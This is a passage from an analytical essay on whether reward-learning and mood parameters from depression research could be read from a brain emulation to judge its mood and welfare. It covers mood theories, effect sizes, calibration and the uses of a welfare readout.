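The two sets of results may be compatible because the Beck Depression Inventory largely measures general distress. Suppose a questionnaire score depends on general distress with a weight of 0.9 and on each specific factor with a weight of 0.3. (These weights are invented, but general distress did correlate highly with every questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used.) The depression-specific factor has a correlation of about −0.16 with w_RPE, and the anxiety-specific factor one of about +0.08. If general distress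 has no link to w_RPE, the correlation between the questionnaire and w_RPE should be

0.3 × (−0.16) + 0.3 × 0.08 = −0.02

Even with 1,833 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.05 to be significant, so this one would not have been significant in the smartphone study. It shrinks mostly because general distress dilutes it, and the rest of the reduction comes from the opposing effect of anxiety. This does not explain why the study found a small positive correlation.

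The evidence that anxiety raises w_RPE is weak. The correlation was significant in only one of the three samples taken separately, and it was slightly negative in the patients (−0.095). The depressed group in the 2017 laboratory study also had normal w_RPE. This adds to the doubt because Rutledge and colleagues had excluded people whose main diagnosis was an anxiety disorder, which should have left less anxiety to mask a reduction. With only 20 healthy people for comparison, though, they could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

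A low w_RPE may mean that a person feels less, or only that they move the slider less. Across people, w_RPE is closely tied to how much the ratings vary (correlations above 0.67), and someone who uses the scale cautiously would have a low value of both. Wang and colleagues tested for cautious use in several ways and found no sign that it explained their results. Cautious use should lower the weights for every kind of event, but when they analysed the three weights together, only w_RPE was clearly lower in people with depression-specific symptoms. This favours a real difference in feeling, although w_CR and w_EV may be harder to estimate.

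Other symptoms may involve other terms. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* reports that patients with and without suicidal thoughts or behaviour did not differ in any parameter of the standard equation. But patients with stronger suicidal thoughts had a lower w_CR, so safe rewards improved their mood less.

### What an inspector should look for

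The happiness equation describes ratings but does not explain what mood is for or how a brain produces it. Several theories address these questions, and they differ on which internal quantity would correspond to mood in an emulation.

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood tracks whether things are getting better or worse. They give the example of an animal that gathers fruit from many trees. If the weather improves and every tree bears more fruit, it would be slow to learn this one tree at a time. Instead, each pleasant surprise improves the animal's mood, and good mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations for all the trees rise faster. A simple version has two rules:

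m ← m + η(δ − m)

perceived reward = r + f × m

Here m is mood, η sets how quickly mood changes, and f sets how strongly mood affects how rewards are perceived. Once expectations have adjusted to the improvement, surprises stop and mood returns to neutral.

On this theory, a lasting fall in reward sensitivity would not by itself cause lasting low mood. The animal would be disappointed for a while, then come to expect less. The causation could also run the other way, because low mood makes rewards seem smaller, which a researcher would read as a low ρ. An inspector would need to find the slow-changing average of recent prediction errors and check that it alters the response to reward.

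Eldar and colleagues describe two ways in which this mechanism could lead to depression. One is a vicious circle in which bad mood makes outcomes seem worse, causing more disappointment and worse mood. The other is slow learning from bad surprises. If an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a learner that updates half as fast after negative errors as after positive ones will come to expect 0.67. The average reward is 0.5, so the average prediction error is −0.17 and mood stays low.

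The reverse case makes it harder to infer mood from learning parameters. A learner that updates half as fast after positive errors as after negative ones settles at an estimate of 0.33, and its prediction errors average +0.17. It underestimates its options, which looks like anhedonia, but the momentum theory predicts that it will be in a good mood.

The average dopamine signal also depends on whether the asymmetry lies in the learning rate or the gain. If it lies in the learning rate, the signal carries the unscaled errors, which average −0.17 or +0.17. If it lies in the gain, the signal carries the scaled errors, which average zero once the expectation has settled. An inspector who averaged dopamine activity would then infer neutral mood in both learners, which would be correct only if mood follows the errors after the gain has scaled them.

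The evidence for the momentum theory is mixed. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that won or lost them $7. Among participants who called themselves emotionally unstable, a win improved mood and strengthened the striatum's response to later rewards, and a loss did the opposite. Later, those who had won the draw preferred the machines they had played after it. *Misperceiving Momentum*, a study of bipolar disorder, cites this and a later experiment as support, along with evidence that activity in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, tracks recent prediction errors.

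However, *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* reports two studies in which a similar draw changed people's mood but not how well they learned which shapes were most often rewarded. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, estimated f in healthy volunteers who did lotteries, quizzes or puzzles. Its average did not differ significantly from zero, and a person's value in one session did not predict their value two weeks later. The researchers also had trouble recovering f from simulated ratings, so their result is weak evidence against the theory.

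Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022) instead modelled mood as "integrated advantage". In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average in the same situation. *The pursuit of happiness* presents this as developing the idea that mood is a moving average of prediction errors. The two models differ when good fortune doesn't depend on what the animal did. If a mouse gets an extra drop of sucrose that would have come whatever it did, the prediction error is positive, but the mouse's action had no advantage over the alternatives. An inspector would therefore have to find what the emulation expected from each action as well as from the situation as a whole.

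In a third theory, mood is an average of the net worth (reward minus cost) of past actions. According to *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, mood of this kind changes how willing people are to take risks, wait or make an effort for a larger reward. The momentum theory assumes that mood changes only learning. The third theory also differs from it in implying that low reward sensitivity (ρ) would cause lasting low mood. For example, if an action yields a reward of 1 three quarters of the time and costs 0.2 in effort, its average net worth is 0.55. Halving ρ reduces this to 0.175 for as long as ρ stays low.

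Blain and Rutledge found that happiness can depend on learning and hardly at all on reward. In their experiment, people chose cars in races. The prize for each car was visible and changed at random, so people only had to learn which car was likelier to win. Their happiness depended on how surprising the chosen car's win or loss was. Models based on this surprise explained the happiness ratings better than models based on how much money people had won relative to what they expected, although people took the prizes into account when they chose a car. If the result is general, researchers could not judge an emulation's mood from its response to larger and smaller drops of sucrose, and would first have to know what it was trying to learn.

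An even simpler model, which counted recent wins and losses but not expectations, fitted the ratings about as well in the changeable task. Carrillo and colleagues also found that outcomes alone explained mood best in all three of their tasks. They are not sure why expectations did not matter, but one reason may be that they inserted an unrelated decision between each outcome and the rating. It is therefore not fully settled whether prediction errors, and not just good and bad results, change mood from moment to moment.

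| Theory | What an inspector would look for | Likely effect of a lasting fall in ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | A running average of prediction errors that colours later rewards | Mood dips, then recovers |
| Integrated advantage | A running average of how much better the chosen actions were than usual | Little lasting effect |
| Net worth of actions | A running average of rewards minus costs that changes willingness to act | Mood stays low |
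| Learning signals | Errors about whatever the emulation needs to learn | Little effect |

Two inspectors could thus agree on every parameter of an emulation and disagree about its mood.

### Whether treatment changes both

If a parameter tracks mood, a treatment that changes one should usually change the other. *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* (Harlé, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a computer game meant to improve reward learning. The study randomly assigned 50 people with at least moderate anhedonia and clinical levels of depression or anxiety to the real training or a sham version. Both groups played 20 short games with four slot machines. The machines' payout rates differed widely in the real version, which makes the best machine easier to find, and were nearly the same in the sham version.

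In a separate test given before and after training, choice consistency (β) rose by 1.13 in the trained group and 0.23 in the sham group, and no other parameter changed significantly. Harlé and colleagues describe β as reward sensitivity, but their model does not estimate reward sensitivity (ρ) separately, so the change could be in either ρ or choice consistency.

Mood changed only slightly. On a scale from 10 to 50, positive feelings rose by 1.2 points in the trained group and fell by 1.6 in the sham group. The difference between the groups was significant, but neither group's change was clearly different from zero. The training did not affect negative feelings. The researchers did not test whether depression or anhedonia improved, but improvement would have been unlikely after about an hour of training.

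An exploratory analysis suggested that training improved mood because it led people to choose the machine they expected to pay best. A simpler possibility is that winning more often cheered people up. The average payout rate was the same in the real and sham training, but the four machines in each game differed more in the real training, so the best one was better. Given the distributions the researchers used, the best machine would pay out about 84% of the time in the real training and 74% in the sham, so people who found it would have won more often in the real training.

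In *A core component of psychological therapy causes adaptive changes*, Dercon, Mehrhof and colleagues (2024) studied one ingredient of cognitive behavioural therapy. They taught about half of their 935 online participants to take a mental step back from their emotions while learning which symbols were usually correct. This group learned about 19% faster from negative feedback and may have chosen slightly more consistently. Happiness declined in both groups during the task, but by the end it had declined about two points less, out of 100, in the group taught to step back.

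The direction of the first change is surprising because Pike and Robinson inferred that patients with mood and anxiety disorders learn faster from punishment than healthy people, so a therapeutic technique might be expected to slow this learning. Dercon and colleagues argue that faster learning from failure can be useful, since the group that stepped back also did better at the task. If so, the same reading could be a sign of illness in one emulation and of healthy coping in another. The parameters were also almost unrelated to participants' anxiety and depression scores, and the researchers did not measure whether symptoms changed.

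The remaining study, by Brown and colleagues, linked improvement during therapy to faster learning from rewards. It is the only one of these treatment studies to follow symptoms and parameters together, but it had no untreated group. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning depressed people to an effective treatment or a control, and measuring the learning parameters, w_RPE, w0 and symptoms several times over the following weeks.

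A drug experiment provides some evidence that dopamine affects momentary happiness. In the experiment, cited by Blain and Rutledge, a drug that raises dopamine made small rewards produce about as much happiness as larger ones. This shows that changing brain chemistry can alter how rewards affect mood, but not that it alters baseline mood.

### The problem of w0

Of these quantities, w0 has the most consistent link to the severity of depression. It is also the hardest to find in an emulation, because it plays no part in learning or choice. Two emulations with identical values of the learning model's parameters (ρ, α, g and β) could make the same choices and learn at the same speed, even if one had a w0 of 60 and the other 30. The methods for reading learning parameters would not detect this difference.

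w0 may not be a single thing. Some researchers treat it as a person's emotional set point, as in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*. Statistically, it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, which could include tiredness, boredom or a habit of keeping the slider near the middle. Its value also depends on how researchers write the equation. In the invented example above, suppose the woman accepts a gamble with an expected value of £1 on every trial. If researchers measured expected values from this average instead of from zero, w0 would rise from 50 to 60 without any change in the woman herself, because the average gamble had been adding 4 / (1 − 0.6), or 10 points.

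It also varies with the situation. Blain and Rutledge found that people with more depressive symptoms had a lower w0 in the changeable task (rank correlation ρ = −0.28) but not in the stable one (−0.07). When Carrillo and colleagues retested healthy people after two weeks, the two estimates of w0 correlated at 0.59 in the quiz and 0.46 in the puzzles, but not significantly in the lottery, which was adapted from the task that first produced the equation. The average of people's ratings was more stable than w0 in the quiz and the puzzles, and fairly stable even in the lottery (0.55). For tracking somebody's mood over weeks, averaging their ratings may work at least as well as fitting the equation.

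Researchers have not agreed on where in the brain such a baseline would be. Eldar and colleagues list how the brain represents mood among their open questions. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, argue that dopamine alone cannot explain the full range of changes in feeling and that a wider network must be involved. Activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula rises and falls with recent events, so these regions are candidates for the changing terms of the equation. A constant is harder to locate with brain imaging, which mostly detects changes in activity within a session rather than its absolute level.

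The process relevant to mood may also be too slow to measure in an hour in the laboratory. *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* reports that people's choices over several days reflected two kinds of learning, one quick but faded by the end of the day, the other slow and lasting. If lasting mood depends on slow processes like the second, parameters fitted to a short task would describe the wrong processes.

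An emulation would remove some of these obstacles, because researchers could record absolute levels of activity for as long as they liked. They could look for a quantity that stays low for weeks while w0 is low and recovers when w0 does. They would need an emulation that could rate its own happiness, since w0 is estimated from those ratings. They would then have to assume that the quantity means the same thing in an emulation that cannot give ratings, such as one of a mouse or of a person left unable to communicate by a damaged scan.

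## What a reading would say about an emulation's welfare

Suppose a keeper finds that reward sensitivity (ρ) is low in an emulated mouse and concludes that the mouse is badly off. This conclusion depends on three claims:

1. The mouse's ρ really is low.
2. A low ρ means that this particular mouse is anhedonic.
3. Anhedonia is bad for an emulated mouse.

Better methods of reading could establish the first claim, but they would do little for the other two.

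### From group differences to one individual

Most of the evidence on depression compares the averages of groups. If patients and healthy people differ by d standard deviations, the chance that a random patient has a higher value than a random healthy person is

Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. This is the source of the 53% given earlier for the difference that Pike and Robinson found in learning from punishment, which is not a measure of anhedonia.

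The table shows how often someone would guess correctly about a person using one exact value and the best cut-off. For a group difference, the guess is whether the person is a patient, given equal numbers of patients and healthy people. For a correlation, it is whether the person's symptoms are above average. Chance is 50% in both cases.

| Measure | Size of effect | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
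| Learning rate for rewards, patients and controls | −0.021 SD | 50% |
| Learning rate for punishments, patients and controls | 0.107 SD | 52% |
| Mood weight on prediction errors (w_RPE) and depression-specific symptoms | r = −0.216 | 57% |
| Baseline mood (w0) and severity of depression, smartphone sample | r = −0.30 | 60% |
| Reward bias, depressed and healthy people | 0.644 SD | 63% |
| Usual standard for a diagnostic test | 1.66 SD | 80% |

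The correlation for w_RPE, which Wang and colleagues found in patients, accounts for less than 5% of the variation in symptoms. The effect for reward bias, from a meta-analysis that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite, is the largest here, but it describes behaviour in a task and could reflect several parameters.

The diagnostic standard comes from Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*. They wrote about autism, but the arithmetic applies to any condition. Even with a difference of 1.66, about a quarter of patients would be within one standard deviation of the healthy average. (Loth and colleagues put this at 40%, but the bell curves they assume give 25%.)

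Fitted parameters are noisy, so exact readings should separate the groups better. But noise would have to make up more than 99% of the variation between people to shrink a true difference of 1.66 to 0.107.

The rarer anhedonia is, the less likely it also is that a flagged emulation has it. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* points out that group studies estimate how likely a brain measurement is in patients, whereas a clinician needs to know how likely someone with that measurement is to be a patient. A readout that meets the diagnostic standard would catch 80% of anhedonic emulations and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If one emulation in ten is anhedonic, only 31% of those flagged would be anhedonic. With a readout as weak as the punishment learning rate, the figure would be 11%, barely above the 10% rate among all emulations.

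Averages can also hide a small group with a large abnormality, as Loth and colleagues emphasise. If a tenth of patients had a ρ two standard deviations below normal and the rest were unaffected, the average difference would be only about 0.2 standard deviations. But values at least three standard deviations below normal would be about 13 times as common in patients as in healthy people. An extreme reading could then be informative even though a mildly low one was not. Researchers would need the distribution of values to find such a group, but studies of anhedonia mostly report averages and correlations.

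### Comparing an emulation with itself or its donor

Researchers could compare each emulation's readings with its own earlier ones. Budaev and colleagues suggest a similar approach for animals, in which keepers would use a "digital twin", a computer model of an individual animal, to judge that animal's wellbeing by its own state rather than by the norm for its species.

This helps if the parameter is stable while the emulation is well. Let R be the parameter's retest reliability. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 1 across individuals, the difference between two readings of the same individual has a standard deviation of

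√(2(1 − R))

With an R of 0.9, this figure is 0.45, so a fall of one standard deviation would stand out clearly. With an R of 0.23, it is 1.24, and the keeper would do better to compare the emulation with the population average. The two comparisons are equally good at an R of 0.5. Of the six retest results in people described earlier, four were below 0.5 for the learning rate from rewards, but only two were for reward sensitivity or choice consistency. Averaging many earlier readings would help by reducing the figure towards √(1 − R).

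It is also unclear how much these parameters change when someone becomes depressed. Brown and colleagues followed patients through therapy, but they linked anhedonia to higher outcome sensitivity, so a keeper who relied on their study would not know whether to worry about a fall or a rise in ρ.

An emulation that was miserable from its first day would show no decline. Comparing it with the donor could reveal a problem that began with the emulation, but not one that the donor already had. A mismatch might also come from a fault in the model, such as missing neuromodulation, and it would not be obvious whether the fault affected mood.

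Even a perfect human emulation might diverge from its donor for good reasons. A commenter on the essay *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* points out that an emulation that knows it is one has less reason to treat pain as a warning of bodily harm. It might also lose interest in simulated food because it no longer needs to eat.

### Which signal would feel good or bad?

The claim that anhedonia is bad for an emulation assumes that the emulation can feel something. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that human emulations would matter morally if functionalism is true, that is, if mental states depend on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism could accept every reading and still deny that any of them concerns welfare. Sandberg's precautionary rule does not settle whether an emulation can feel anything.

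People who think a learning system could have feelings disagree about which part of the learning equations corresponds to those feelings. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, associates pleasure with the reward itself. Tomasik doubts that the prediction error (δ) is pleasure, because the dopamine response moves to the cue that predicts food, yet most of the pleasure of a meal comes from eating it. On Tomasik's view, a low ρ is directly bad, because every reward brings less pleasure for as long as ρ stays low. But dopamine would be the wrong place to look for that loss, and Tomasik cites evidence that the ventral pallidum, a structure near the striatum, contains "hedonic hotspots" that amplify liking.

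Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agree that pleasure corresponds to reward, but define happiness as the prediction error:

happiness = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here V is the total future reward that the agent expects, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In their example, a passenger is enjoying a free drink when she hears that the plane's engines have failed. She is unhappy despite the pleasure of the drink, because her expectations have collapsed. Lecorps and Weary (2024) suggest in *Animal affect, welfare and the Bayesian brain* that animals' feelings may likewise depend more on their expectations than on their situation.

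Daswani and Leike prove that average happiness is zero for an agent that knows its world perfectly, because good and bad luck cancel out. A lasting fall in ρ would therefore make an emulation unhappy only for a while, as in the momentum theory of mood.

They also prove a result that makes erratic choice look worse than anhedonia. Some learning algorithms estimate what the agent would get if it always chose the best option, even when it sometimes chooses another, so the agent gets less than it predicts on average. In the earlier example, where two options pay out 75% and 30% of the time and choice consistency (β) is 3, the agent's prediction errors average −0.09. Halving β changes that average to −0.15, while halving ρ changes it to −0.08. It is uncertain how far brains learn this way.

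The evidence for this definition is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike tested it on happiness ratings from a smartphone game with over 18,000 players. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, against 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. The two models are hard to tell apart in this game because players expected to win about nothing on average, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly the same. Daswani and Leike also acknowledge that their definition does not explain why people differ in baseline happiness, which is a serious gap in a theory meant to help explain depression.

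*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) makes the stronger claim that valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience, is identical to "goal-relative prediction error". A learner needs to know whether an outcome was better or worse than its target, and Berg thinks the direction of the error cannot be separated from how it feels. Berg compares this claim to the discovery that heat is molecular motion, arguing that when two things have the same structure and do the same job, the simplest explanation is that they are one thing.

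This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can measure feelings in a simple learning program and check that they match its computations, as physicists could when they measured temperature without assuming anything about molecules. In a human experiment that Berg cites as evidence, people received the same painful heat and the same dose of a painkiller, but expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit and expecting harm abolished it. This shows that expectations can change pain, but not that pain is a prediction error.

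Berg also holds that a fully expected penalty still feels bad, because it thwarts a goal. The standard equation gives such a penalty a prediction error of zero, so on this view valence must depend on the goal and not just on the expectation. In anhedonia, the effect of a low ρ fades if feelings depend on expectations, but if they depend on goals, it could last for as long as the goals stay out of reach.

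Berg's view also implies that a system that does not learn does not feel. If Berg is right, a keeper could end an emulated mouse's suffering by switching off its plasticity, provided that the mouse was not also learning through changes in its activity. On the other views, the mouse might still suffer and only lose its ability to learn.

One objection to Berg is that animals deprived of dopamine stop working for rewards but still show most of the usual signs of enjoying them. Berg replies that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation with two kinds of feeling, but leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal. Liking is the crucial case for anhedonia because many anhedonic people report less enjoyment as well as less desire.

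Berg proposes testing the theory by reversing the sign of the system's internal evaluation. If the theory is right, the system should start learning to do worse, and its reports of good and bad feelings should reverse too. If only one changed, this would count against the theory. Researchers could run this test on a human emulation, though it might be cruel.

### Units and the zero point

Even if researchers agreed on the right signal, the meaning of its size would still be unclear. They could know how much value each spike represents to the neurons that receive it and still not know how much pleasure a given number of spikes corresponds to.

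Daswani and Leike want a measure of happiness that stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, since this does not change which actions are best. Their definition preserves only the sign of happiness, so they accept that its size can't show which of two agents is happier. But halving ρ is the same as halving every reward, so by this standard general anhedonia would be only a change of unit. That is a reason to doubt the standard for animals, because a mouse with half the usual ρ and a normal β chooses less consistently, which a mere change of unit would not cause.

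The zero point is no easier to find. Suppose sucrose is worth 1 to a mouse and water is worth 0. Now subtract 2 from everything, including the mouse's expectations, so that sucrose is worth −1 and water −2. The difference is unchanged, so the mouse makes the same choices. Tomasik shows that this holds generally for an agent with a fixed lifespan, and concludes that the sign of a reward can't by itself separate pleasure from suffering. He considers several other places to draw the line:

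- Whether the agent would prefer the experience to nothing. An agent that could end its life would do so if all its rewards were negative and it valued death at zero. But a simple agent has no concept of death, and people can tell pain from pleasure without considering how long they will live.
- Whether the agent seeks the experience or avoids it. These are often hard to separate, because an animal that seeks food is also avoiding hunger.
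- Whether the experience involves the brain's system for reward or its system for punishment. Tomasik cites a theory in which serotonin signals punishment much as dopamine signals reward.

The last option suits an emulation best, because researchers could see which system was active. Fruit flies, for example, have largely separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. But this option assumes that activity in the punishment system feels bad. The baseline firing rate of dopamine neurons is a poor alternative because it marks the absence of surprise. If a mouse were in constant pain that it fully expected, its dopamine neurons might fire at the baseline rate.

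Less pleasure also does not amount to suffering, because lowering ρ shrinks a reward's value towards zero but can never make it negative. An emulation would be worse off than in a neutral state only if something else were bad, such as effort. In the earlier example, where a reward comes three quarters of the time and effort subtracts 0.2, the average net value becomes negative when ρ falls below about 0.27. Jaffré and colleagues found that more anhedonic volunteers tended to be more sensitive to effort and fatigue, but the link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

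If the same change dulls punishments too, an emulation with a painful life might suffer less. But it might also keep wanting things it no longer enjoys, which would be bad on any view that values getting what one wants.

*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* offers a definition on which the absence of rewards produces negative feelings, and a reward is anything an animal will work for. An anhedonic animal's life contains few rewards, so anhedonia seems bad on this definition. But if the animal will no longer work for sucrose, sucrose is no longer a reward, and it is unclear whether its absence should count against the animal's welfare.

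### Calibration

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by matching internal signals with reports of how the subject feels. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls such reports the gold standard for healthy adults, although people can lie, misremember or struggle to describe their emotions.

Some researchers already look for brain signals that change with mood in depressed patients with electrodes in their brains. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a project in which researchers record activity twice a day from the subcallosal cingulate, a region that surgeons stimulate to treat depression. The patients also rate themselves and keep video diaries, which the researchers can compare with the recordings. A human emulation could rate its mood in the same way while researchers recorded everything inside it.

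Calibrating the reading against the emulation's reports would show which signals predict those reports, but not whether the reports express feelings. An accurate emulation of a depressed person would say it was miserable whether or not it felt anything, because it copies the mechanism that produced such statements in the donor. Functionalists would regard the copied mechanism as good evidence of feeling, but the calibration adds nothing to their case.

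An emulated mouse can't give reports at all. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* divides the difficulty with animals into two questions, which species are conscious and what the conscious ones feel. *Bridging the Gap* adds that researchers often move from human feelings to animal measurements through a series of inferences that they never state. For an emulation, the series would be:

1. In human emulations, a certain signal falls when reported mood falls.
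2. The mouse emulation has a corresponding signal.
3. The mouse's signal has the same relationship to the mouse's mood.

Anatomy could support the second step. The keeper wants to know about the third, but the human data can't establish it. Researchers could check whether the mouse's signal falls after chronic stress and recovers with antidepressants, but this assumes that those treatments change the mouse's mood. The checks are still worth doing, because coincidence would be a less likely explanation if the signal behaved as expected under many different treatments. Tomasik thinks that depression-like behaviour may be a reasonable guide in agents that closely resemble mammals, but doubts that it extends much further, so the argument would be weaker for an emulated fly.

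Small error signals can also support opposite conclusions about welfare. Budaev and colleagues suggest that consistently small prediction errors may mean an animal is coping well, because its world matches its expectations. But a low prediction-error gain (g) would also make the error signals small. A keeper could distinguish these explanations by giving the emulation an unexpected reward, which should produce a normal response if the emulation is coping well and a weak one if its gain is low.

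### Three uses of a readout

How accurate a readout needs to be depends on what keepers do with it.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Keepers treat or shut down an emulation that was well | The emulation suffers, and nobody looks further |
| Alarm that prompts other checks | Keepers make unnecessary checks | The emulation suffers until another check finds the problem |
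| Evidence of change after an intervention | Keepers adopt a treatment that does not help | Keepers abandon a treatment that does help |

Diagnosis is the most demanding use of a reading, because the keeper acts on the reading alone. Mistakenly shutting down a human emulation might be comparable to killing someone. None of the effects found so far is close to meeting the usual diagnostic standard. Even if a readout met it, most of the emulations it flagged would be false positives if only one in ten emulations was anhedonic.

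Errors seem to matter less when the reading is used as an alarm, since a false alarm leads only to a further check. The keeper might test the emulation's responses to other rewards and to punishments or, if it can answer, ask it how it feels. Neville and colleagues propose something close to this for laboratory animals.

An alarm from a weak readout may never change what the keeper does. If missing a problem is N times as bad as making a check, a check is worth making when the chance of a problem is greater than 1/N. Suppose that one emulation in ten is anhedonic and a miss is five times as bad as a check, so the threshold is 20%. With a readout that meets the diagnostic standard, the chance of a problem is 31% after an alarm and 3% otherwise, so the keeper would check only after an alarm. With a readout as weak as the punishment learning rate, the chance is 11% after an alarm and 9% otherwise,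 so the keeper would never check. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a check, the threshold would be 2%, and the keeper should check every emulation whatever either readout showed.

More frequent readings produce more false alarms. If a healthy emulation has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, independently of other days, about 63% of healthy emulations will have at least one within 100 days. Keepers who get used to false alarms may start to ignore real ones. They might also take a normal reading as a sign that all is well, although an emulation's baseline mood can be low without affecting any learning parameter.

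An emulation is most useful for measuring change after an intervention. Researchers could start two copies from the same saved state and treat only one. Because the copies begin with identical parameters, differences between individuals don't obscure the result. If both copies also receive the same random inputs, any difference in their readings must come from the treatment. No experiment on living animals can match this, but running more copies may create more suffering.

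Studies of brain stimulation in people offer a rough precedent. In *Intraoperative neural signals predict rapid antidepressant effects of deep brain stimulation*, surgeons recorded activity from the subcallosal cingulate of eight depressed patients before and after their first stimulation. A week later, the patients' depression scores had fallen by 45.6%, and the improvement correlated with a decrease in one of the recorded signals. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) also reports that cingulate activity tracks recovery. These signals are not learning parameters, and the researchers could link them to mood only because they could assess the patients' depression separately.

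An intervention can also change a reading directly without improving mood. A drug that made dopamine neurons fire more for the same prediction error would raise the measured response to sucrose even if the emulation enjoyed sucrose no more than before. Tomasik raises a similar problem with simple tests of sentience, and links it to Campbell's law, which holds that people tend to distort any measure they use to make decisions. He proposes using several measures. For an emulation, these should include some that the treatment does not act on directly, such as whether the emulation starts to explore again or seeks out company.
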